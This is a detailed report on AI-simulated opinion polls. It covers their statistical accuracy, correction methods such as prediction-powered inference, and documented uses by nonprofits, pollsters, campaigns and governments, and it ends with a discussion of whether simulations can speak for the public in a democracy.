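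A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question, more than nine times the 1.4 points that the formula gives for 5,000 synthetic respondents. Verasight quotes about $4.50 per interview for its own panel, so 58 interviews would cost about $260.

Even an effective sample size of 58 is generous by the standards of an ordinary poll, because the researchers used a cautious formula that makes their intervals much wider than usual. For GPT-4o, the chosen sample size was about 116 synthetic answers (58 × 2), which gives a margin of at least 0.36 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1, or 18% of the scale's length. The usual formula would give a narrower interval with only ten real people. The effective sample size is therefore more useful for comparing models or subjects than for calculating a margin of error to publish with a result.

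The guarantee is also weaker than the 95% target. The researchers used 231 of the opinion questions, or three-fifths, to choose the sample size, and with that many their theorem guarantees coverage of only about 86%. In their tests on the remaining questions, however, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

The method gives one number for all questions, which can hide large differences between them, as a rough calculation from Verasight's results shows. On an evenly divided question, a random sample of n people has an average error of about 40/√n points. The June 2026 system's average error of 6.7 points therefore matches that of a sample of about 35 people. Its error of 1.8 points on the vote for Congress corresponds to a few hundred people, and its error of 12.8 points on the Venezuela strike to ten at most. All three figures come from comparing the AI poll with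 interviews. Without the interviews, the pollster would have seen 1,000 simulated people answering every question.

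## How far can a sample of real people correct an AI poll?

A pollster who interviews a few hundred people can use their answers to measure the model's error on a question and then subtract it. This correction makes even a badly biased model safe to use. Whether the model saves many interviews depends on how well it predicts the differences between individual people's answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

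The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply to large American surveys. It needs a survey of n people and a much larger file of N people, such as census records, with the same background facts but no answers to the survey question. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is

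(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

Here f is the model's prediction of a person's answer from their background, and Yᵢ is a survey respondent's real answer. Background is written X̃ⱼ for people in the large file and Xᵢ for people in the survey. The first part is an AI poll. The second part is the average gap between the respondents' real answers and the model's predictions for the same people.

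The table applies this to the question about checks on gun buyers under 21, using invented numbers and 500 respondents. Model B predicts 15 points more support than model A in every group.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support, whole population | 78% | 93% |
| Predicted support, the 500 respondents | 80% | 95% |
| Actual support, the 500 respondents | 70% | 70% |
| Average gap | −10 | −25 |
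| Corrected estimate | 68% | 68% |

Model B makes a much worse AI poll, but the corrected estimates are identical because its extra 15 points appear in both parts and cancel. The correction works on average for any model. Over many random samples, the second part averages the true figure minus the model's figure, so adding the model's figure gives the true figure.

The estimate is 68% rather than 70% because the model predicted slightly more support among the 500 respondents than in the population. This suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many likely supporters, so the method subtracts 2 points, which is the AI's only contribution. Ordinary weighting makes a similar correction, so a pollster who already weights by the same background facts would probably gain less from this method.

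Survey statisticians have used this idea for decades. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is algebraically the same as one that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976.

A poor model can make the result noisier but can't bias it. In the behavioral-economics data that Ye and Yoganarasimhan studied, the basic formula gave a less precise estimate than the human answers alone on 37 of 68 questions, and made almost no difference on another 21. A later version fixes this by multiplying the AI's adjustment by λ, the same number between 0 and 1 that Ye and Yoganarasimhan use to calculate rectification difficulty. In the example, a λ of 0.5 would subtract 1 point instead of 2. When the model's predictions are useless, λ is zero and the estimate is the survey result.

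### What the correction is worth

If the simulated sample is very large and λ is well chosen, n real respondents are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

respondents, where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's real answers. The table shows what this means for 500 respondents on an evenly divided question. The last column prices the gain at the $4.50 or so per interview that Verasight quotes for its own panel.

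| Correlation | Equivalent respondents | Margin of error | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.4 points | $0 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 4.2 points | $220 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 3.8 points | $750 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 2.6 points | $4,000 |

The gain grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the correlation. A model whose answers have a correlation of 0.3 with people's answers explains only 9% of the variation in them, and the other 91% still has to be estimated from the survey.

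Published results mostly fall below 0.3. Wei and Zhu tested 37 questions, mostly about opinions, from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another national survey. They used census records on more than three million people as the large file. The best language model increased the effective sample by an average of 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys achieved larger gains of 7.5% and 12.2%.

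The next table compares these results with others. Where a study reports only the gain in precision, the table gives the correlation that would produce it.

| Test | Correlation | Worth of 500 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ye and Yoganarasimhan) | 0.12 | 508 |
| Opinion questions, best language model (Wei and Zhu) | 0.17 | 514 |
| Digital twins built from more than 500 answers | 0.20 | 521 |
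| Opinion questions, statistical model (Wei and Zhu) | 0.26 | 538 |
| People's rating of their own health, GPT-5 mini (Wei and Zhu) | 0.44 | 622 |

On a typical political question, then, a language model adds the equivalent of 10 or 20 people to a survey of 500. The digital twins might add less than that in practice, because the method needs the same background facts for the whole population, and nobody has 500 survey answers from every American. Wei and Zhu used only facts that the census records also contain, such as age, education and occupation, which are poor predictors of many political attitudes.

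A correlation of 0.8 is possible in favorable cases. Argyle and colleagues' model matched 90% of reported votes, which corresponds to 0.8 if the vote is evenly split and the model makes equally many mistakes each way. But in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted nearly the same 2024 presidential vote for everyone, even though its personas included party registration. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't help the correction. Gemini's answers also barely varied on questions about Gaza, and λ was zero on seven of those nine questions and on five of eight about Ukraine. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest that safety training may make models less likely to express partisan preferences.

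The correlation also depends on how the simulated respondents are produced. Cummins (2025) compared 252 methods and found that they varied substantially in how well they ranked real participants. A pollster therefore can't assume that a correlation from another study applies to a new poll.

Wei and Zhu argue that even small gains matter for a large public survey, since they improve many estimates without new interviews. That is a good reason to make the correction, but the statistical models in their study would usually be the better choice. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also found that four conventional models predicted individual respondents better than any of four language models.

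Language models have one real advantage over statistical models trained on survey answers, because they can answer a new question for which no survey answers exist. On self-rated health, GPT-5 mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers, and clearly better than one trained on 100.

### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapts this method for planning studies. It treats human answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as potentially informative observations. Its power analysis finds the best combination of expensive human answers and cheap predictions for a given study.

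For a poll with 500 real respondents and a correlation of 0.3, the formulas above give an effective sample of 524 after adding 500 simulated people and 545 after adding 5,000. An unlimited number would bring it to 549, so there's little reason to simulate more than a few thousand.

To match the precision of a survey of 1,000 people, a pollster using a mixed design needs 910 interviews if the correlation is 0.3, and about 973 if it is 0.17, the figure for opinions in Wei and Zhu's test. At 0.17, the pollster saves 27 interviews, or about $120. At these correlations, the savings on an opinion poll are too small to make much difference, though Broska and colleagues hope that mixed designs will give more researchers access to costly evidence.

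The number of interviews needed to correct an AI poll depends on the response rate, the weights, the subgroup and how much people's answers vary, so there is no universal minimum, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). The correction is itself an estimate from a sample, and with 100 respondents and a weak model, its margin of error is about ten points.

Correcting an AI poll's results for subgroups requires real respondents from each subgroup. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied one overall correction to a survey about diet and then checked seven subgroups. The error shrank for six of them, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. In a political poll, a single correction could correct the overall result while leaving large errors in opposite directions for Republicans and Democrats.

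### Mixing in synthetic answers without a correction

The simpler method of treating real and synthetic respondents as a single sample can make a poll less accurate while making it look more precise. Suppose that 60% of the public supports a proposal, and a survey of 500 people finds exactly that, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The pollster then adds 5,000 synthetic respondents, 70% of whom support the proposal. The combined result is 69%, with an apparent margin of error of 1.2 points, which excludes the true figure.

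Adding fewer synthetic people, or giving them less weight, reduces the error they introduce. If the model's figure is off by b and opinion is evenly divided, the combination of survey and simulation with the smallest average squared error gives the entire simulation the weight of 0.25/b² real respondents. For an error of 6.7 points (b = 0.067), the average in Verasight's June 2026 test, that is about 56 people. This number is the same whether the pollster interviews 500 people or 5,000, so the simulation can add less to a larger survey.

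Nobody knows b for a new question. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) looks for combinations of the number and weight of AI responses that still give valid confidence intervals, and tests them on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require knowing b in advance, because it measures the error on the question itself.

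### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Another way to use human answers is to fine-tune the model on them. Suh and colleagues' SubPOP dataset (2025) contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and shows how 22 subgroups answered each one. Krsteski and colleagues included fine-tuning on this dataset in their tests because Suh and colleagues had found that such fine-tuning also worked on new surveys and subgroups.

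The tests covered three questions: how many calories people had eaten in a day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the true figure, before any correction.

| Method | Calories | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas, no fine-tuning | 88% | 48% | 31% |
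| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 181% | 45% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |

Fine-tuning on SubPOP made little difference to the two opinion questions and made the calorie estimates much worse. SubPOP contains opinion questions, so it's not surprising that it didn't help with diet. Fine-tuning on the same survey worked very well for calories, but that survey had already asked people the same question, and reusing each person's previous answer gave an error of 8%. Three questions are too few to show that fine-tuning generally fails on new opinions, but these results don't justify skipping the interviews.

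Krsteski and colleagues then corrected every method with answers from 100 real people. With a well-chosen λ, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%, and the effective sample grew by up to 14%. Without λ, the effective sample shrank by about a third or more. The chosen values of λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the 100 human answers, which accounted for most of the improvement.

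A pollster who wants to both fine-tune a model and correct its results has to divide the human answers between the two. A fine-tuned model fits the answers it has seen unusually well, so reusing them for the correction would make its errors look too small. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers on the diet question, using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction gave the smallest bias. They recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning only when the goal is a better simulation for other uses, such as asking follow-up questions.

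### Extracting opinions from social media

Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, use a language model to infer real people's likely demographics and vote from their social media accounts, rather than to imagine respondents. They sampled accounts that had recently posted about the main candidates before the 2020 presidential election. The model filled in something like a survey form for each account, and its labels tended to agree with those of human raters.

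People who post about politics aren't typical voters, so Cerina and Duch weighted the results using multilevel regression with post-stratification and added a term to correct for the sample's bias. They report that their state estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight.

This method has an advantage over simulated respondents because it uses new posts from real people. Those posts can change when opinion does, even if the model's training ended years earlier. However, the published test is a backtest. The method also needs people to post about the subject, and they post far more about a presidential race than about local zoning. Weighting can't fully represent people who never post if their views differ from those of similar people who do.

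### Dividing the questions between the model and people

Gong and colleagues propose relying more on the model where their error predictor predicts it will be accurate, and more on interviews elsewhere. The simplest version would use only the model for some questions. This saves interview time, but the pollster still has to recruit people for the remaining questions, so dropping half the questions from the interviews would usually cut the cost by less than half.

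For average sentiment, the direct-distribution answers missed by 14.7% of the scale on average. Suppose a pollster uses the model only for the half of the question-group pairs with the smallest predicted misses. If predicted and actual misses both follow a bell curve, the predictor's record implies an average miss of roughly 9% of the scale in that half. A random sample of about 20 people would have about the same average miss on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

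That trade-off may be reasonable for a small group, because a survey of 1,000 people has an average of only 50 in each of the study's 20 groups, and some would have fewer than 20. It's a poor one for the overall result, which the survey can estimate from all 1,000 respondents.

The averages also include some very large errors. Under the same assumptions, about 12% of the pairs given to the model, or about 100 of the 840 marked safe, would belong to the worst quarter, with misses of roughly 20 points or more. The pollster would have no human answers for these pairs, so nobody would discover the errors.

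A cheap safeguard is to ask a small random sample of people the "safe" questions as well. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points, so the pollster would usually notice a 20-point error in the AI poll but not a 5-point one.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose a safer method. They put every question to some people and use the predictor only to set how many. If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the number of people should be proportional to the square root of the question's rectification difficulty, so a question that is four times as hard gets twice as many people. In their simulation with the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, 5,000 answers allowed an average of about 38 per question, and the allocation based on the predictor ranged from 22 to 80.

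A question wrongly marked easy gets too few respondents, which widens its margin of error. The pollster can see the wider margin in the results, whereas a wrong answer from an unchecked model looks like any other. But margins calculated from as few as 22 people are themselves unreliable.

This allocation reduced the average squared error by 10.5%, about as much as collecting 12% more human answers. The AI correction alone reduced it by only 1.5%. Much of the remaining reduction may not require AI, because a pollster could use old surveys to find which questions divide people and assign more respondents to those. Part of the gain also came from assigning more respondents to questions that counted more in the score.

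### Questions without a survey

All of these corrections require human answers to the question being corrected. A pollster could instead use the error measured on a similar question, but errors can differ widely even within one subject, as Verasight's did on immigration. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues more generally that a model's success on some tasks isn't sufficient evidence that it will succeed on related ones.

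The human answers must also be unbiased, because prediction-powered inference treats them as the truth. If the people who respond are 3 points more favorable than the public in a way that weighting can't fix, the corrected estimate will be 3 points too favorable. Wei and Zhu acknowledge that the method doesn't remove this kind of bias.

A town council that wants to know what residents think of a new zoning rule, for example, probably has no earlier survey. If it interviews 500 randomly chosen residents to correct an AI poll, it already has a survey with a margin of error of 4.4 points. At a correlation of 0.17, adding the AI poll would reduce that to 4.3 points.

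## Who uses AI polls in politics and government, and how do decisions go wrong?

Businesses are the best-known customers for AI polls. Political and government use is harder to document, because campaigns rarely reveal how they do their research and many public claims come from companies promoting their own products. The clearest case is a poll on maternal health that reached American news readers in March 2026.

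### The maternal health poll

Heartland Forward, an Arkansas nonprofit, was launching a plan to halve the US maternal death rate. It commissioned a poll from Aaru, a New York company that simulates people using demographic and behavioral data. The Axios article *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported on March 19 that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without telling readers that Aaru had simulated those people. Axios later added a description of Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change, but the sentence still refers to "a majority of people".

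Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) put trust in physicians at 52.6% and trust in nurses at 52.1%, so an error of three points could have turned both majorities into minorities. The average error in Verasight's June 2026 test was more than twice that. The question also seems to have been about whom people trust as messengers on maternal health, which isn't the same as whether they trust their own doctor.

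Heartland Forward (2026) drew much bolder conclusions. Its press release announced "a clear national mandate" and bipartisan support for reform, and mentioned the simulation only in a note near the end. The note lists groups defined by geography, race, gender, insurance and education, but not by party, so it's unclear what the claim of bipartisan support is based on.

Some of the findings were about experiences rather than opinions. Nearly 60% of the simulated respondents reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated people have no such experiences, so this figure is a guess about how common complications are. In the Baltimore test described earlier, GPT-4.1's guess about how many residents had recently opened their windows was off by more than 26 points.

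Heartland Forward also told readers that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. Simulated people don't get tired of answering questions, but researchers have found substantial bias in AI polls.

Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated several of the figures, including the 88% of Americans who supposedly see maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning the simulation. The same story covered a policy dispute in Arkansas, the only state that hasn't extended Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, from 60 days after birth to a year. A state legislator told Axios he was interested in bringing back a bill to do so in 2027. In May, the US health department, HHS (2026), announced an agreement with Heartland Forward to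 advance maternal health. None of this shows that the simulated figures influenced a decision, but they were circulating among people who make such decisions.

### Polling companies and newspapers

Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute published a poll that combined 373 real people with 114 AI agents, according to forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin. The agents made up 23% of the sample. Counting all 487 as people would lower the calculated margin of error from 5.1 points to 4.4, even though no more people had been interviewed. If the agents' answers differed from the public's by 10 points, they would also shift the result by 2.3 points.

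Even Ben Warner, who co-founded Electric Twin, a British company that sells simulated audiences, didn't consider this approach very defensible. Silver Bulletin already excluded the institute's polls from its averages because it classifies the institute as an amateur pollster. Another poll aggregator, 50+1 (2026), announced it would exclude every poll with AI respondents, including polls that mix them with real people.

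Established companies are also developing these products. Qualtrics, which makes survey software, announced in March 2026 that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* (2024) describes an experiment in which the polling company Ipsos used AI personas to explore how undecided British voters might react to election promises. YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins, and the British pollster Savanta sells access to simulated individuals and focus groups. These products show that pollsters expect demand, but they are not evidence that any party or government has based a decision on them.

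Digiday, a trade publication, reports that The Times of London worked with Electric Twin to simulate a panel drawn from its 642,000 subscribers, which it uses to help plan its products. This carries less risk for the public than reporting simulated answers as news, because a mistake would mostly harm the newspaper.

### Campaigns

One of the earliest claims of campaign use comes from Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (April 2023), which quoted a strategist who had tried synthetic polls and focus groups the year before and found the answers indistinguishable from real people's. The strategist had asked simulated swing voters and Trump supporters whether Trump should run again. The experiment was informal, and it is much easier to sound like a voter than to match the percentages in a survey.

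More recent claims come mostly from vendors. Key (2026) reports in *It's kind of like magic* that Aaru advertises its technology as "used to select candidates for office". The company Prime Radiant told Key that it was working on a tool for an upcoming British mayoral election. The tool would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street, using simulated residents based on social and economic data. Neither claim comes with a named candidate or evidence that the advice worked.

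The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns are using the method, they are "keeping it incredibly quiet". Use may be rare, or users may not want to admit it. Hagner also works only with Democrats, and Republicans may be more willing to try it.

Aaru's forecasts have a mixed record. Roytburg (2026) reports that the company simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count, but one close result could be luck. On the day before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. Its estimate of her overall chances, 50.5% three days before the election, was close to Silver Bulletin's 48.2%, so the forecast wasn't outlandish. But it doesn't support Aaru's claim to be more accurate than traditional polling.

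A scandal over invented polls shows how readily politicians cite favorable results. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a recent college graduate admitted to making up the poll results published by a firm called Median Strategies. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass had posted about one of the polls, which showed her almost 12 points ahead, as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. She deleted the post after the poll turned out to be fake. These were not AI polls, but a politician who doesn't check whether a poll is real probably won't check how accurate an AI poll is either.

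### Governments

There are few documented cases of public bodies consulting synthetic respondents, and none shows a government adopting or dropping a policy because of an AI poll. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate how communities will react to policies, but it doesn't name any government body that does so.

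*Before It Goes Public*, from Singapore's technology agency GovTech, describes the clearest example, an app called Echo that lets officials show a draft announcement to AI personas before publishing it. GovTech built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups and showed them an announcement of $2 billion to help employers raise the wages of lower-paid workers. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the costs and regulation, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once three years of funding ran out. Officials could answer the first objection by explaining the available support more clearly, but the second was about the policy itself.

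GovTech Singapore tells officials to treat these reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and to use them to prepare better focus groups rather than to hold fewer of them. Echo doesn't estimate what percentage of Singaporeans hold either view, so it isn't really an AI poll.

Key cites a 2025 report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. This secondhand account doesn't show that the results affected any policy.

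Electric Twin has close ties to the British government. Warner was the prime minister's chief adviser on data during the pandemic, and IT Brief UK reports that a former senior civil servant will advise the company on ethics. But when Warner spoke to Government Transformation for *Permission to go*, he only proposed uses for the Treasury and the energy department, and he complained about how hard it is to sell to government. Prime Radiant's co-founder, who also has a product to sell, told Key there was "very little appetite" for synthetic data in policy work.

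Governments also use AI to analyze what real people have told them, which is different from using AI to simulate people's answers. The British government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes Consult, a tool that sorts the thousands of responses people may send to a public consultation, though it might misclassify some of them.

### When 58% support is a minority

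Suppose a campaign wants to know whether conservative white women support a proposal, and an AI poll puts their support at 58%. The direct-distribution answers that Gong and colleagues studied missed average sentiment by 14.7% of the scale on average, with a standard deviation of 14.0%. Together, these imply a root-mean-square error of

√(14.7² + 14.0²) ≈ 20.

On a yes-or-no question, this is about 20 percentage points. The group's majority is really opposed if the AI poll has overstated support by more than 8 points. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance of this is

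P(Z > 8/20) ≈ 0.34,

where Z is a standard normal variable. So there is roughly a one in three chance that most of the group opposes the proposal. A random sample of only six people has about the same typical error.

The table shows the same calculation for other results. The first and last rows use the maternal health poll's figures for trust in physicians and support for more federal funding.

| Simulated support | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points | Typical error of 20 points |
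|---|---|---|---|
| 52.6% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 58% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 65% | Less than 1% | 7% | 23% |
| 78.8% | Less than 1% | Less than 1% | 7% |

*Chance that real support is below 50%*

Most errors would not overturn the majority for federal funding. But if the typical error is 10 points or more, the majority that trusts physicians is only slightly more likely than not to be real.

The one-in-three chance depends on the assumptions. If AI polls overstated this group's support by 5 points on average, with the root-mean-square error still at 20 points, the chance would rise to 44%. If they understated it by 5 points on average, the chance would fall to 25%. The bell curve may also be slightly wrong. With a root-mean-square error of 20 points, it implies an average miss of 16 points, but Gong and colleagues found 14.7. A distribution with more small errors and more very large ones would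 fit better and lower the chance to about 28%. The calculation also ignores anything else the campaign knows about the group, such as how it voted on a similar proposal.

None of these changes makes 58% a safe basis for an expensive decision. If the campaign sends the group 100,000 leaflets promoting the proposal, it may remind most recipients why they disagree with the candidate. By comparison, if 58% of a random sample of 100 group members supported the proposal, the chance that most members opposed it would be only about 5%.

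The risk grows when a campaign compares many groups and picks the one with the most support. Suppose 20 groups are all evenly divided, and the AI poll's errors are independent with a typical size of 20 points. The highest simulated result would be about 87% on average, and the campaign would spend its money on that group even though it was no more supportive than the others. Similar groups tend to have similar errors, which would reduce this effect, but choosing the group with the highest result will still favor those whose support the model has overstated.

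Campaigns also need to know which voter characteristics go with which opinions. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) cites an early comparison of ChatGPT with the American National Election Studies, in which 48% of these relationships differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a third of those, or about 15% of all the relationships tested, ran in the opposite direction. Such a reversal could lead a campaign to advertise to older voters when younger ones were more sympathetic. Newer models may do better, but an accurate overall result wouldn't show whether they do.

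### How false confidence grows

A client who knew the typical error was 20 points would probably not rely on a result of 58%. The danger is that the client believes the error is much smaller.

Decisions can go wrong when a company measures accuracy on familiar questions and a client applies the figure to a new one. StatSocial advertises that its digital twins came within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote, but that is weak evidence of how well they would predict opinion on a new zoning rule. Much of the encouraging research has the same weakness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* warns that it comes from a small number of known surveys and experiments, which could have been in the models' training data.

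A client can make the same mistake by assuming that an AI poll is as accurate for subgroups as it is overall. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the firm's first test, AI polls came within four points on common political questions, but missed by 10 points on average for subgroups and by as much as 30 for the smallest ones. The Democratic pollster Natalie Jackson gave Silver Bulletin the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted for both Trump and abortion rights in 2024. An AI poll could get the presidential vote right and still miss these voters.

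Another problem is that "accuracy" can mean several things. Gong and colleagues' error predictor had a test R² of 0.526 for overall fit but only 0.268 for average sentiment. Someone who applied the higher score to average sentiment would expect its estimate of a poll's error to be off by about 10 points, when it would typically be off by 12. That difference is modest, but reading 0.526 as a measure of the AI poll's accuracy would be a much worse mistake. There is no documented case of a campaign making these mistakes, but commercial claims make similar ones easy.

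Electric Twin advertises 96% accuracy, which means little unless a client knows what the company counted as accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes an earlier study whose digital twins were 72% accurate, or 88% relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Both numbers are legitimate, but a salesperson would naturally choose the higher one. In market research, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that a widely quoted result of 90% of "human survey reliability" doesn't mean that AI predicts purchases with 90% accuracy. The study compared simulated shoppers with people's answers to hypothetical questions, not with what people bought.

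A client may also treat several results as independent evidence when they share the same error. Suppose a party builds its platform on five proposals, each with 58% simulated support and a typical error of 20 points. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that a majority opposes each of the five is about 0.5%. If the same bias affects all five equally, that chance is 34%. The real figure would fall between these, depending on how closely the errors are related.

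Errors in AI polls often run in the same direction. Verasight's Senate forecasts leaned toward Republicans overall, and every model that Parikh and colleagues tested overstated Harris's favorability. The maternal health poll found at least two-thirds support for three policies in all 15 places it covered. Those 45 results are weaker evidence of a consensus than they appear, because they all came from one company's simulation. If it overstated how much people want the government to spend on mothers' health, all 45 could be too high.

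50+1 says it excludes AI polls from its averages partly because adding more of them could reinforce an error instead of canceling it out.

Finally, a pollster can try many prompts or models until a result suits the client. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Salford and University College London had six AI models simulate a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in northern England. They gave each model the same briefing and drew the voters from the same synthetic electorate of 42,265 people, although two simulated only 1% of it. *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (University of Salford, 2026) reports that the simulated vote share for Reform UK, a right-wing party, ranged from 38.5% to 80.5%. Four of the six models predicted a Reform win. Labour won with 54.8%, and Reform got 34.5%, so even the lowest estimate for Reform was too high.

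A Reform strategist and a Labour strategist could each have found a model that showed their side winning. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with Labour at 60.7%, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known on the day to trust this model. Someone could still use its success to advertise AI polls for the next election.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Shor and colleagues found that reordering a persona's details made results vary with a standard deviation of up to 4 points. With that much variation, a pollster who tried ten orders and published the highest result would overstate support by about 6 points on average, making an evenly divided public look like a 56% majority.

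Without intending to deceive anyone, a campaign might reject results that seem implausible and keep adjusting the prompt until the answer matches what it expected. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), Cummins found that most of the choices researchers make in creating simulated samples are defensible, yet can produce very different results, even with data from published studies. So readers may be unable to tell from a single published result whether the pollster chose it from many.

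### Where AI polls could still help

The strongest argument for AI polls is that they can improve decisions that would otherwise rest on guesswork. Warner recalls working on the British prime minister's green industrial plan, when many questions had no survey data and there was no time to collect any. A government may also want to test a tax proposal without revealing it to hundreds of respondents.

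Message testing is probably the safest use. A campaign could show fifty versions of a leaflet to simulated voters, look for confusing or offensive wording, and try the best few on real people. If the simulation misses a problem, the campaign can still catch it before printing anything. Simulated respondents can also help with early drafts of survey questions, as the task force for the American Association for Public Opinion Research suggested, because the final answers still come from people.

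*Fake Plastic Voters*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, proposes rules for when political parties should use simulated focus groups. In an interview with Karpas (2026) for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli said that parties shouldn't use them to learn how voters make sense of politics, because simulated voters don't capture the silences, embarrassment and body language of a real focus group. Whether a party should use them to decide what to do depends on how easily it could reverse the decision and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Using them for internal brainstorming would usually be fine, but using them to decide whether to join an alliance would not.

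The hardest case is a town council that can't afford a survey. Sanders and colleagues generated 56,000 answers for about $18, so almost any council could afford an AI poll. Without one, the council may rely on whoever comes to meetings, and those residents may be even less representative than the simulation. An AI poll could at least suggest objections that the council hadn't considered.

Using the percentages would be much riskier for the council, because it would have no local survey to check them against. If the AI poll's typical error were 20 points, as in the earlier example, a survey of 50 randomly chosen residents would be more accurate, with a typical error of about 7 points. That survey would cost about $225 at Verasight's price of roughly $4.50 per interview, but a national panel would have few members in a small town, so the council might have to contact residents itself.

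## Can a simulation speak for the public in a democracy?

If AI polls became as accurate as good surveys on every question and for every group, a town council could spend a few dollars to learn what its residents think of a zoning rule. The only remaining reason to interview them would be that asking people matters in itself.

Isaac Asimov took this idea further in "Franchise", a 1955 story about the 2008 presidential election. A computer called Multivac picks the most representative American, a store clerk named Norman Muller, asks him about things like the price of eggs, and uses his answers to determine who has won every elected office, without anyone voting. Morris, who led several of Verasight's tests, calls this a dystopia that opinion polling is edging toward. RealClearMarkets' *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue* (2026) retells the same story in favor of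 AI polls. Even if Multivac were never wrong, Norman's neighbors would have lost their say in who governs them, but it is less clear that people lose anything when pollsters stop surveying them.

### What being asked adds

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to "ask real people about their views". She says polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face.

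This is a statement of principle more than an argument. A fuller version might go like this:

1. Officials in a democracy should respond to what people tell them, not only to what they can work out about people.
2. Giving an opinion is something a person does. People can refuse, change their minds, or say something the pollster didn't expect.
3. An AI poll produces the answer without anyone having done this.
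4. So even a perfectly accurate AI poll can't fully replace asking people.

The public's ability to surprise pollsters is a reason to doubt that an accurate simulation would stay accurate. It adds little beyond that, because a perfectly accurate simulation would predict the surprises too. Nate Silver comments in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* that a model might make a reasonable estimate of what a young Black Trump voter would say, but that a campaign won't detect a shift in such voters' opinions unless it reaches them. Someone would have to keep interviewing people to find out whether the AI polls were still right.

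An AI poll gives people no way to refuse to answer. Someone who hangs up on a pollster has kept her opinion to herself, even if the pollster estimates it from similar people's answers. A perfect simulation would also reflect people's changes of mind, but officials would learn of those changes without people having decided to tell them.

A critic could reply that surveys give very few people a voice. A survey of 1,000 people reaches about one American adult in 270,000, and respondents can usually choose only from answers the pollster has written. The best defense is that Pew selects homes at random, so nearly every adult has some chance of taking part, much as courts call citizens for jury duty. Most people never serve on a jury, but few would conclude that courts should replace juries with predicted verdicts. The comparison is limited because a poll, unlike a verdict, isn't binding.

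### A democratic defense of AI election polls

*The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, 2025) defends AI polls that predict how people will vote. The paper covers more than synthetic respondents. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, for example, Cerina and Raymond Duch use a language model to interpret real people's social media posts.

Their first premise is that machine learning could predict votes in much finer detail than before, and their second is that this predictive power is potentially desirable for electoral democracy. They defend the second premise against four objections, about privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation.

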